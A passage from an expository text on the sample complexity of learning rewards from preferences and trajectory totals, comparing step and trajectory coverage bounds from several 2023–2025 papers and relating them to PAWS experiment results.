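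A Markov reward lowers these numbers when it makes d smaller. With two actions at each of twenty steps, a step utility has 40 unknown values, while a utility that scores every sequence of actions separately has more than a million. Non-additive utilities can also have a small d. The office manager's standard for crossing the hall wasn't Markov, but it needed only two trajectory features.

The slope α of the Bradley-Terry curve also matters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards of two single steps differ by at most 1, where the slope is about 0.2 and 1/α² is about 26. The total rewards of two ten-step trajectories can differ by 10, where the slope is about 0.000045 and 1/α² is nearly 500 million. This is a worst case, and comparing trajectories of similar quality would avoid much of the increase in 1/α².

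### When the data are fixed

An agent that can't collect new trajectories depends on what the stored ones cover. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows the reward to depend on the whole trajectory. The paper's algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the preference judgements nearly as well as the best one. For each policy, it finds the function under which the policy compares least favourably with a reference set of trajectories, and it chooses the policy that does best in this worst case. This discourages the algorithm from choosing a policy that relies on behaviour missing from the data.

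If the true reward is in the set of candidates and the noise curve is known, the policy falls short of any chosen target policy by at most

√(c C² log(𝒩/δ) / (α²N)),

with probability 1 − δ. N is the number of comparisons, 𝒩 the size of the set of candidates in a suitable sense, α again the smallest slope of the noise curve and c a constant. C measures how much worse the learned reward can be on the target policy's trajectories than on the data. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling C also takes four times as many.

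In the worst case, C² equals the trajectory coverage, the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. Suppose the data come from a robot that chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of twenty steps, and the target policy always takes the first. Each action the target policy takes is only twice as likely under that policy as in the data, so the step coverage is 2. But its whole trajectory is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove more generally that a step coverage of K can come with a trajectory coverage of K to the power H.

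Zhan and colleagues prove that step coverage is not enough in general, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. Some datasets with good step coverage leave a shortfall that doesn't shrink, however many comparisons they contain.

For example, suppose a robot chooses action a or b twice, and the data contain only the sequences aa and bb, equally often. Each action appears half the time at each step, so the step coverage of any policy is at most 2. Suppose also that both sequences have a total reward of 4. The step rewards could be (4, 0) for aa and (0, 4) for bb, which makes ab worth 8 and ba worth 0. Swapping the two pairs makes ab worth 0 and ba worth 8. Both cases fit the data equally well, even though the reward is Markov and every single step is well covered.

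*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from this lower bound that learning from stored preferences is strictly harder than learning from stored rewards. But the difficulty depends on what the judge compares. When she compares single actions in a state by their optimal advantage, Zhan and colleagues' algorithm only needs the data to cover states and actions. It fits the advantages and acts greedily on them, which works if the best action usually beats the others by a clear margin.

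Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about totals. They assume that the reward is a sum over steps, that it belongs to a known set ℛ, and that the data D come from running one Markov policy. The learner sees only the total for each trajectory, which lies between 0 and 1. It fits step rewards so that their sums match the totals as closely as possible. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated return of any policy is then at most of order

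H^{3/2} √(C_step log(|ℛ|/δ) / |D|),

where C_step is that policy's step coverage. The number of trajectories needed for an error of ε is therefore of order H³ C_step log(|ℛ|/δ)/ε². Jia and colleagues extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons, and show that DPO's need for data also depends on step coverage and not on trajectory coverage.

In the coin-tossing example, H³ C_step is 16,000 and the trajectory coverage is about a million. With only five steps, they would be 250 and 32. If we ignore the other factors, the bound that uses the Markov structure is smaller for tasks of 12 or more steps.

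The two results are compatible because Jia and colleagues assume that the data come from one Markov policy. If the robot's state doesn't record its first action, such a policy can't produce both aa and bb without also producing ab and ba. For example, a policy that chooses each action half the time produces all four, and we can tell from the totals for ab and ba which rewards are right. The lower bound allows data in which the choices at different steps are correlated.

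Jia and colleagues also consider learners that can restart a task from an intermediate state, and so can measure how much an action changes the expected outcome instead of inferring it from totals. This change is called the action's advantage. They prove that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, works as a step reward. This is potential shaping again, with that policy's expected return from each state as the potential. Using the expected return after each action as the step reward can fail because it counts the same outcome repeatedly. If success gives a reward of 1 at the end, an agent that is certain to succeed would receive a total of 2 by finishing in two steps and 5 by finishing in five.

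### When the agent collects its own data

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that choose which trajectories to try. The reward is again a sum over steps, but the agent sees only a noisy total. It also has a set of candidate value functions, which must contain the true one and fit together under the Bellman equation. The number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best policy is of order

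C_cov d H³ / ε²,

leaving out logarithms. Here d measures the complexity of the candidate functions, and C_cov is the step coverage that the best possible dataset would give for all the policies under consideration. This is only about H times the bound for a similar algorithm that sees every step's reward. Bradley-Terry comparisons of trajectories give the same rate, with an additional factor that depends on the judge's noise.

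The algorithm fits rewards and values together, and favours combinations that predict a high return until the data rule them out. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because a wrong reward may send the agent to places where it learns nothing that would correct the error. The standard reward-learning loop also fits the reward first, so an accurate fit to the comparisons so far doesn't guarantee that the next ones will be informative.

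Chen and colleagues also found tasks where step rewards are much more informative than totals. In a family of two-step tasks with known dynamics, a learner that sees each reward needs about d²/ε² episodes, where d is the number of unknown weights. A learner that sees only the sum needs a number that grows exponentially with d. They show that learning from the sum is as hard as a known problem in which an action earns nothing until it points in almost the right direction, so the learner has to search without guidance. The true reward is Markov in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the learner sees the rewards separately.

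### Reconciling the theorems with PAWS

According to the theorems, a learner can fit step rewards to totals or comparisons with a reasonable amount of data, but in the PAWS experiments the step values were poor guides to action. Part of the explanation is that the results of Jia and colleagues concern the returns of policies, which are sums. Two step utilities that differ by potential shaping can assign very different numbers to the same action, but a planner that adds the numbers up will choose the same policy with either. The single-step version of PAWS doesn't plan, so each number has to be right by itself. Preference Transformer, which passes its step scores to a reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 73.5% with 500 comparisons, better than the 67% and 63% from single-step weights. The methods differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that planning partly makes up for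 poor step values.

The amount of data also matters. For 64-step segments, H^{3/2} is 512. With 500 trajectories, and with the coverage and logarithmic factors set to 1, the bound on the error in the return is about 23, while the largest possible return is 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of this size. It describes how the amount of data needed grows with the length of the task, and the experiments measure performance on datasets far too small for the guarantee to be useful.

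PAWS also benefits from additivity, because it fits its advantages as sums over steps. Its results are evidence against using the per-step terms separately when data are scarce, but they don't count against additive utilities in general.

The source of the data may matter most. Taranovic and colleagues mixed four policies of different quality, so good actions mostly appeared with other good actions and bad with bad, much as in the dataset of aa and bb. Good segments are easy to identify in such data, but there is less evidence about which step made them good. Earlier experiments, including those on Contrastive Preference Learning, often made imperfect data by adding independent random noise to an expert's actions. An expert with independent noise is a single Markov policy, which is what Jia and colleagues assume. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better on these noisy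 data, because the quality of the actions varies within each segment.
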